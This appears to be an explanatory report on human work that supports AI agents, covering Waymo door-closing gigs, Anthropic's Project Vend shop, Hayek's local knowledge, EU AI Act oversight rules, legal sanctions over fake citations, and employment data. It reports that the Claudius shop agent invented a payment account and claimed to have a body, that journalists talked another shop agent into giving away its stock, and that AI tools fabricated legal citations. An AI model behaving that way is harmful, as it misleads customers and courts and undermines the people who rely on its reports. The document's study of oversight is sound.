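The same profile lists uses with more obvious value, such as photographing shops, picking up supplies and helping an AI-managed laundromat. It also lists filming household chores to train robots. Because the footage is for a future model, this falls outside human-in-the-loop work even when an agent arranges it.

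### Closing car doors

The evidence of demand is firmer for a much duller job, closing car doors. A Waymo won't drive off with a door open, so a passenger who leaves one open can strand the car until someone shuts it. A remote worker can see the open door but can't close it.

In early 2026, the delivery company DoorDash offered a driver in Atlanta $6.25 to go to a Waymo car and close its door, plus $5 once the company had verified the result. Waymo and DoorDash confirmed that they were running a pilot. In Los Angeles, people could earn up to about $24 for the same task through the roadside help app Honk.

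Closing a car door takes a second, so Waymo is mostly paying for someone's trip to the car. This favours a company like DoorDash, whose drivers are already on the road near most of the cars. RentAHuman's 787,000 profiles would average fewer than 8,000 per country if they were spread over 100 countries, even if none were duplicates, and many of those people may be far from the job or no longer looking for work.

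The job of closing Waymo's car doors may not last, because the company's next model has powered doors that the car can close itself. A motor in the door does the work, so Waymo didn't need a robot that could walk up to the car and push the door shut.

### Shops run by AI agents

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for an experiment called Project Vend. A Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and did other physical work for an hourly fee.

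The division of labour mostly worked, but the shop lost money because of Claudius's decisions. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. At first it lacked this local knowledge, but it kept charging $3 after a customer pointed out the free drinks.

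Claudius also got confused about having a body. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address, and later told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blazer and tie.

The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is many generations old. Newer models did better in a second phase later that year but still made odd mistakes with staff. After someone reported a theft, Claudius offered that person work as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

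Customers could also talk the agent into bad deals. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI agent in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. The journalists were trying to break it, and most customers are less determined. But an ordinary shopkeeper would have known that reporters were likely to test the shop, and would have become suspicious after the first giveaway.

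In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna interviewed and hired people to work there. Andon Labs is their legal employer, because a person or company has to be the other party to the contract. According to JURIST, an agent has no legal identity, so a worker who doesn't get paid can't sue it.

### Knowledge of time and place

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of local knowledge in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued against central planning because a planner would need facts that are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about their own situation. Hayek called this knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail empty or half full, and an estate agent who knows about short-lived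 opportunities.

Hayek thought that statistics couldn't give a planner local knowledge, because compiling them means adding together things that differ in place and quality. He concluded that the person on the spot should make the decision. That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce.

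An AI agent in an office is in a similar position to the planner. It can read far more than any planner could in 1945, but only facts that somebody or something has recorded. The wholesaler's agent could not have worked out from the invoice and the receipt that eight drills were on a lorry.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to say how. The economist David Autor used this idea in "Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth" (2014) to explain why computers had taken over so much routine work but not the tasks that need common sense and flexibility. Programmers couldn't write rules for those tasks because nobody could state the rules people follow when doing them.

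Autor also saw two ways around the problem. Engineers can simplify the surroundings so that a machine needs less flexibility, as Waymo does with its powered doors. Or a machine can learn from examples, without anyone stating the rules. AI models have since made enormous progress this way, and can recognise faces and write tactful letters.

Better AI should help more with tacit knowledge than with local knowledge. Suppose an experienced warehouse worker can tell from the sound of a tap that a tile is cracked, but can't explain how. Cracked tiles sound much the same everywhere, so a model could learn this from enough recordings. The dispatcher could state her knowledge in one short sentence, but past data doesn't contain what happened this morning, so training on more examples should hardly help.

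### What users' expertise adds

The best large-scale evidence on what people contribute comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

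Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. The rating doesn't depend on programming ability. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spots the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

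| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| User gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The researchers adjusted these figures for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month, and whether the user had a software job. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, with experts doing only slightly better than intermediates. Profession mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, there was firm evidence of success 34% of the time for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else.

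A typical prompt from an expert also led Claude to take more actions: 12, compared with about five for a novice.

The link between expertise and success may come partly from how the researchers measured them, because Claude judged both from the same transcript. For example, a user who asks for tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as firm evidence of success. The difference in how often users give up is harder to explain this way. Anthropic also doesn't know whether anyone used the finished code.

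The study can't separate local knowledge from general expertise either. Some of the accountant's reconciliation rules are in any textbook, so Claude probably knows them. Others may exist only because her company merged two sets of accounts three years ago. If users mainly contributed deep knowledge of their field, experts would probably do much better than intermediate users. The small difference fits better with users mostly needing to know their own situation and what they want, though it could also mean that many tasks were too easy to need an expert.

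### Which facts a machine can record

Sensors, better records and robots could remove much of this work, some of it cheaply now. If each trip to count pallets costs the wholesaler $15 in staff time, and a camera over the loading bay with counting software costs $600 a year, the camera breaks even at 40 counts a year. It would therefore save money at a busy warehouse, but not for a builder who receives tiles twice a year.

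A record is useful only if someone needs it before it goes out of date. A supplier may change its opening hours twice a year, so two updates can be enough to answer hundreds of queries. But a dispatcher who typed in every change of plan in case a customer asked might make 200 entries a week to avoid three phone calls.

| What the agent needs to know | How often it changes | A cheap way to find out |
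|---|---|---|
| How many pallets arrived | Every delivery | A camera over the loading bay |
| Whether tiles inside a box are cracked | Every delivery | A person opens the box |
| A supplier's opening hours | A few times a year | A shared record |
| Where a lorry is | Every minute | A tracker on the lorry |
| Why the dispatcher changed the route | Several times a day | A phone call |
| The lowest price a supplier would accept | Whenever its order book changes | Quotes from its competitors |

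The lorry's position changes fastest of all, but it is among the easiest facts to record because a tracker sends it automatically. The effort of recording a fact depends less on how fast it changes than on whether someone has to stop and write it down. Hayek's shipper would now find some of his work easier because large ships broadcast their positions by radio, but he would still have to ask whether a particular captain could wait a day for more cargo.

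An agent can make that call too, and may do better than a person if it can phone 50 shippers at once. But agents often fail to notice that a fact is missing, so they don't know to ask.

Recording a fact also doesn't ensure that an agent will use it. Even strong agents do badly when they have to piece together the facts of a long project from thousands of messages and files. A company that records every meeting may give its agent more to search without making an important remark easier to find.

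Robots could eventually do more of the lifting and inspecting, but many still need a human operator for part of the job. For a rare task, such as opening one box of tiles, sending someone already in the building will probably remain cheaper for a long time than buying a machine.

People also withhold some facts. A supplier won't publish the lowest price it would accept, or tell a customer that it is short of cash, and better sensors won't reveal either fact. Competing quotes can reveal some of this information, much as Hayek's prices do, and a clerk who has dealt with the supplier for ten years may hear the rest over the phone. Employees can have similar reasons to withhold what they know. If the wholesaler values a clerk because she knows which customers pay late but always pay, she has little to gain from entering that knowledge in a database for the agent.

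## Human approval required by law and liability

A law may require a person's approval even when an AI system has all the facts and makes fewer mistakes than a person would. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 2% of creditworthy loan applicants and its loan officers wrongly refuse 4%. Using the software alone would halve the mistakes, but someone would still have to be responsible for the rest. A court can fine a bank or bar a lawyer from practising, but punishing software achieves nothing. Insurers can price a doctor's mistakes from decades of claims, but they have almost no claims for a model released last month. A refused applicant may also have information the software lacked, such as that an unpaid bill belonged to the previous tenant, and needs to tell someone who can reverse the decision.

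Law and liability don't always require a person to approve each case. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and made it pay, even though no employee had approved the advice. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Appeals can also take fairly little staff time. If the bank decides 10,000 applications a month, a six-minute review of each takes 1,000 hours. If the bank instead reviews only appeals, 2% of applicants appeal, and each appeal takes half an hour, that falls to 100 hours. But many people whom the software wrongly refuses will never appeal, often because they don't know it made a mistake.

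### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems are either used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and controlling borders, or built into products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices and lifts. The wholesaler's invoice agent is not high-risk, but software that ranked applicants for the clerk's job would be.

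The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the full text of what the system must enable those people to do, as appropriate and in proportion:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
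- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

The deployer must then find suitable people. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to have competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a person to approve each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a list of suspects. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police, border, migration and asylum work. For other systems, oversight must suit the risk, so a person who watches and can stop the system may be enough.

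None of these duties apply yet. Most were due to start on August 2, 2026, but on July 24 the EU published a law postponing them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products. The new law also lets the EU limit how far the Act applies to a product if that industry's rules already contain similar requirements.

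The duty concerning automation bias will be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines what it means for a law to name this bias. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but the cause may be the deployer's staffing, such as a quota that leaves 30 seconds per case. Excessive reliance on the system is also hard to prove when nobody knows what the right decision was. Making people aware of the bias may not help much, since the physicians in Pakistan who did worse with flawed AI advice had all taken a course on evaluating AI advice.

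### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

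European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on each one. They expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the result.

Courts have also looked at how much a decision depends on an automated system, even when a person formally makes it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that the lender "draws strongly" on. The score falls under Article 22 even if the lender's employee is the one who refuses the loan. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't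 shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

Neither court set a minimum amount of human work, and a high rate of agreement with the software wouldn't show whether there was enough. If loan officers agree with the software 99% of the time, the software may be excellent or the officers may not be looking. Planting errors and seeing whether the officers catch them could show which.

### Health insurance in California

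Since January 1, 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. They must consider the patient's history and the requesting doctor's recommendation.

A signature doesn't guarantee that the signer has read the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account and said its software was a simple sorting tool that helped pay doctors faster. The California law doesn't set a minimum time for a review, so a regulator has to work out from an insurer's records whether its doctors considered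 each patient.

### What lawyers have to check

Lawyers have a stricter duty. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies it, regardless of who or what wrote it. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned two lawyers for more than two dozen fake citations and false statements of fact. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. The judges wrote that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer hasn't personally "read and verified". They did not expressly find that AI had produced the fakes (LawNext, *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations*, 2026).

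Confirming that a case exists is not enough. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes three other problems that are harder to see.

| What can be wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look it up in a database of court decisions |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Read the case |
| Another court has overturned it | Use a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a case |
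| The argument gives away something the client needed | Ask a lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Software can do most of the work in the first and third rows. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's guide, has a program that checks a brief's citations against the more than 18 million in its database. Connecting an AI to a legal database doesn't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found false information in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that look up sources before answering. Today's tools are probably better, but the error rate must be very low for a brief with 30 citations to be free of mistakes.

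The duty to read every case also doesn't shrink as the AI improves. Suppose reading a case takes 15 minutes at $400 an hour, the lawyer notices 90% of fakes, and each fake she misses costs $15,000. By the cost rule for reviews, reading pays for itself if more than about 0.74% of citations, or one in 135, are fake. If the AI invented one citation in 1,000, a lawyer who considered only the money would stop reading, but the court would still expect her to read every case.

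### Invented citations and their penalties

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. It had 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list that reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Both lists depend on somebody noticing the problem, so the true number of such filings must be higher.

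Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, though that number may rise as he finds more decisions. He mainly credits better AI models for the decline, and told Robert that he doesn't consider the total large. But the database would miss many subtler mistakes, because judges are unlikely to sanction a lawyer for citing real cases in a weak argument. In research that Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

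The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs. The court was harsher because they had refused to explain how they checked their citations and had accused it of harassing them. The lawyers had skipped verifying the citations, and the judges complained that they had to check every one themselves.

Fake citations cost the lawyers more in a federal case in Oregon about a family winery. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) lists the sanction separately from the other side's legal bill, which made up most of the total. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes the total as a $110,000 fine, the highest penalty as of June. The judge also dismissed the case for good. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports evidence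 that a client helped produce the fake citations.

An Ontario tribunal suspended a lawyer for six months after her urgent family-law motion cited three cases that didn't exist and a fourth that contradicted her argument, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026). She had also misled the court about how she prepared the document. California's state bar charged two lawyers in spring 2026 over false AI-generated content, and a third agreed to a suspension, according to California Courts' *Two Attorneys Face Disciplinary Charges, Third Agrees to License Suspension* (2026).

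These penalties are easier to defend than many others in human-in-the-loop work, because the lawyers could have found the fakes in minutes, while many other overseers have no check that simple.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't oversee algorithms as the policies assume, because they tend to accept wrong advice and often make the decision worse when they overrule an algorithm. Later experiments on reviewers mostly support him.

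He also argues that the rules do harm. A human check makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, so an agency can adopt software that it couldn't otherwise justify. When the software fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Whether he is right depends on what would happen without the rule. Fraud accusations from Michigan's unemployment system were often wrong even when a person was involved, but they were wrong much more often when no one was. If the state was going to use the system anyway, a poor human check was better than none. But if the promise of a human check persuaded officials to use it, the rule may have led to thousands of false accusations.

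Mitchell and colleagues extend Green's complaint to AI agents. They argue that rules list what overseers must understand and be able to stop, but hardly address whether anyone can do this for each decision an agent makes. They also find that most of the burden falls on users, although developers decide what users can see.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the confused pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish argues that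 the automation had also left them with little practice for such an emergency and little understanding of what was happening.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention, a known problem when people monitor automated systems. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

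Courts can distinguish between someone who neglected a check and someone who had little chance to make it. In the Oregon winery case, a local lawyer must pay 15% of his opponents' costs and fees, about $14,200, for a brief that an out-of-state colleague filed. Mealey's reports that the local lawyer had failed to take a meaningful part in the case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge sanctioned two lawyers but not their local colleague. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but still took responsibility.

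### Evidence that oversight works

One reply to Green is to require overseers to have competence, training and authority, as Article 26 does. This helps when reviewers don't understand the system or don't dare to overrule it, but it does little for well-trained reviewers who stop noticing mistakes because mistakes are rare.

Another reply is to require evidence, before a system goes into use, that its overseers catch errors. Green himself recommends this. If the bank's loan officers catch 14 out of 14 planted errors, the bank can be 95% confident that they catch more than 80%, because officers with an 80% catch rate would catch all 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). For a realistic test, the errors should be as rare as in normal work. At one error per 100 cases and six minutes per case, the test would take 140 hours.

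*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that the usual methods of compliance testing don't easily fit the AI Act's oversight rules. A checklist can confirm that staff took a course on automation bias, but only an experiment can show whether they still resist a wrong answer. A bank can afford such an experiment, but it costs far more than filling in a form, and the result goes out of date when the bank changes its model, screens or workload.

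Green's main proposal is institutional review. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, present its evidence that human oversight works, and get approval through a process open to the public. People would then make the most important decision before the system is running, when they have time to think and can still say no. The agency's leaders would also be answerable for the choice. A review board can become a formality too, but the public can at least read its reasons, which is rarely possible when an employee approves a decision with a click.

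### Auditors

Some new rules create work for people who check a company rather than its individual decisions. Under a New York City rule enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test each year whether the tool selects men and women, or people of different races, at different rates. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

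*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by deciding that its recruiters, not the software, really make the choice, in which case human involvement on paper leads to less checking.

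*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that a law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028. Auditors of a developer's safety practices have to compare what it promised with its records, interview staff and repeat some of its tests. This takes scarce expertise but few people, because the amount of work depends on the number of developers, not on the billions of tasks their models carry out.

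Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The commitments are voluntary. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start before they know what to measure the companies against. The auditors will also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they judge will be hiring them. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they work under established accounting standards and can lose their licences for approving false accounts.

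## How much of this work exists and who does it

Statisticians can count auditors because they have a job title, but no standard occupational category covers most other human-in-the-loop work. The wholesaler's second clerk may spend all day checking an agent's payments, but official statistics still count her as a bookkeeping clerk, as they did when she made the payments herself. The US government's Standard Occupational Classification has 867 detailed occupations, and none is for people who check or supervise AI systems. Officials are revising the list for 2028, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even a new category would miss people who do this work only part of the day, such as the finance manager who approves the crane hire.

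No country publishes a total for this work. Several kinds of records each cover part of it, and some also count people who label training data.

### Official statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now sorts occupations into four levels of exposure to AI, using five datasets. Three estimate which tasks AI could do or help with, and two use records of what people actually use AI for. A high rating for bookkeeping doesn't distinguish clerks whom an AI agent may soon replace from clerks who spend their days correcting one.

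Employment figures have the same weakness, because they count a customer service representative as one job even if that person now takes only the calls a chatbot couldn't settle. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 exposed occupations, with about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. If these occupations had grown as fast as total employment, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. Customer service representatives were among those with the heaviest losses.

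Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market in mid-2026. A gap of 100,000 jobs doesn't contradict that finding, because it is less than 0.1% of US employment.

A time-use survey would measure this work better than a count of jobs, because it could record twenty minutes of checking in an ordinary day. The US Department of Labor wants to add questions about AI to its American Time Use Survey, according to PolicyRisk's *Labor's Job Survey to Fine-Tune Social Security Disability Calls*. The answers will help only if the questions separate checking an AI's work from using AI in general.

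The closest figure so far comes from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which found that US workers used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025. That averages about 2.3 hours in a 40-hour week. Only part of that time went to checking, but people also check results after closing the tool and read AI-written text from colleagues. The survey also predates most of today's agents.

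### Job advertisements

More than a million US job advertisements asked for AI skills in 2025, or 2.8% of the total, according to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). The number rose by 66% in a year. PwC, a consultancy, used data from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements.

Lightcast counts a job advertisement as an AI job if it lists at least one skill from a list the company updates every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). The count includes advertisements for engineers who build models and may include those for specialists in AI ethics, but it leaves out a clerk who corrects an AI agent's invoices if the advertisement lists only "accounts payable".

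Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, used software to group the text around each mention of AI in several hundred thousand job advertisements from July 2024 to June 2025, to see what employers meant by it. About 52% of the advertisements concerned building AI or using it directly, and nearly 14% concerned AI in recruitment. Roughly a quarter did not make clear what the AI was for. In food preparation, 95% of the mentions were about recruiting tools, such as chatbots that arrange job interviews.

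None of Hiring Lab's five categories is reviewing or supervising AI. This suggests that employers seldom advertised it as a separate job, although the software could have merged a small theme into a larger one. Advertisements also leave out the many employees who have this work added to their existing jobs.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed company records come from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines the company's employment records with logs of AI use, calendars, internal messages and interviews with 17 employees. In August 2026, agents started by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study's methods.

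The study assumes a 40-hour week for each employee and counts the hours of every sub-agent that an agent starts, so these ratios don't measure supervision. An engineer who sets ten sub-agents to work before an hour's lunch adds ten agent hours and may have nothing to do until they finish.

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. That share doesn't measure human work, because an agent that waits an hour for a ten-second answer adds an hour of waiting. The study excludes waits of more than 30 minutes when it counts agent hours, but it may not exclude them from the 80% figure, which would then include nights when an employee went home and left a session open.

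Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may matter little, because a waiting coding agent doesn't block a street the way a stopped Waymo car does, and its idle time costs far less than an engineer's. Letting it wait is therefore often sensible.

The waiting can still be unpleasant for the employee. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from one employee's description of the work. Another employee compared the agents to children who are as upset about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. When agents can't tell which requests are urgent, the employee has to sort them.

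Meta-work, such as writing standing instructions and monitoring agents, rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. These figures are shares of sessions, which can last from two minutes to most of a day and don't include meetings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) mistakenly says that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents.

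An automatic classifier labelled 22% of 2,000 chats as this kind of work, based on one-line summaries. It counted reviews set up for other agents, monitoring dashboards and notes on working methods. It apparently did not count an employee reading through a report she had asked for, so the 22% probably leaves out much of the checking. The share was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%.

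Wilmers and colleagues also calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the output. Much of the output is code that tests can check, or intermediate steps that nobody needs to see. In finance, someone has to choose which parts to skip, and the agent's mistake may be in one of them.

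Junior employees fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. In other departments, the junior share barely changed. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, so it may still have more junior technical staff than before. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors doubled. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

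Anthropic is not a typical employer. It builds the agents, its staff are unusually good at using them, and its rapid growth would have changed its hiring anyway. It also hasn't published the underlying data. Outside researchers in *The Guardian* questioned the motives behind the study because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, Bot Mutiny reports. These are good reasons not to apply the 22% figure to other firms, but they don't explain why meta-work at Anthropic more than doubled in about six months.

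### Interviews at 58 companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the results can't represent the economy as a whole, as Faisal notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026).

Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Nine had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off.

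Several companies moved staff to work the models couldn't do, such as code review and judgment in sales. Anthropic said the approach was to "shift people's jobs toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish" (Cawley, 2026, *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs*). This fits what Anthropic found in its own offices, but the interviews don't include hours, so it's unclear from them how much reviewing the staff now do.

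Some checking would not appear in any log of AI use. Employees at one company spoke of "Claude grenades", long AI-written messages that a few enthusiasts sent to everyone else. A message that took the sender seconds might take a colleague more than ten minutes to understand. If 20 people each spend ten minutes on it, the company loses over three hours, but the logs show only one short session.

Employees who hide how much time AI saves them also have a reason to exaggerate in surveys how long checking takes. An executive at one of the companies found that staff were hiding these savings because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Their caution is understandable, because only 7% of the AI uses with a clear benefit helped employees directly, while 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs.

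### Customer service

Most published figures on how often chatbots pass customers to a person come from companies that sell chatbots. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a better source because it reported on its own customer service, though it was also trying to impress future shareholders. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, which means people handled about 1.15 million.

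Klarna estimated that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. At 160 hours a month each, that is about three minutes of work per chat. The chats that people still handled were probably harder. If those took nine minutes each, people would still have done 60% of the work, even though the assistant handled two-thirds of the chats. The share of chats escalated to people can therefore understate their share of the work.

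Making it hard to reach a person can also make the AI look more successful than it is, because a customer who gives up may count as a case the AI settled. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", and that the company would recruit people again so that a customer could always reach one. Klarna planned to let them work remotely and choose their own hours, and hoped to attract students and people in rural areas. It kept the AI assistant, which it estimated was doing the work of 853 agents in November 2025.

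Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, also misjudged how many people it needed. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts, saying a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union said calls were rising and the bank was asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted the jobs had not been redundant. Calls to one line can fall while the total grows, so neither claim alone shows how much work was left for people.

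### Added to a professional's job

People with other job titles do much of the human-in-the-loop work. A programmer reviews an agent's code, and a lawyer reads the cases it cites. They do this in their existing jobs for their usual salary, so no payroll shows what the checking costs.

In May 2024, the median annual salary in the US was about $133,000 for software developers and about $49,000 for bookkeeping clerks, according to official figures. One day a week of a developer's time spent reviewing agents' code would cost an employer about $27,000 a year in salary. A day a week of a clerk's time would cost less than $10,000.

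Late in 2025, most of Anthropic's employees said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude, according to the company. The rest of the work usually needed supervision and checking. Employees also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, such as building a convenient dashboard. Checking this extra work adds to a person's day without replacing any earlier task.

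Some programmers appear to spend a large part of their week working with agents. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That figure includes time spent writing instructions and making decisions as well as checking, and it does not cover the many employees who rarely use an agent.

The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. At some of the 58 companies, supervisors used AI-written reports on workloads and error rates to ask employees immediately why they had slowed down. This pressure gives employees a good reason to approve an agent's work quickly.

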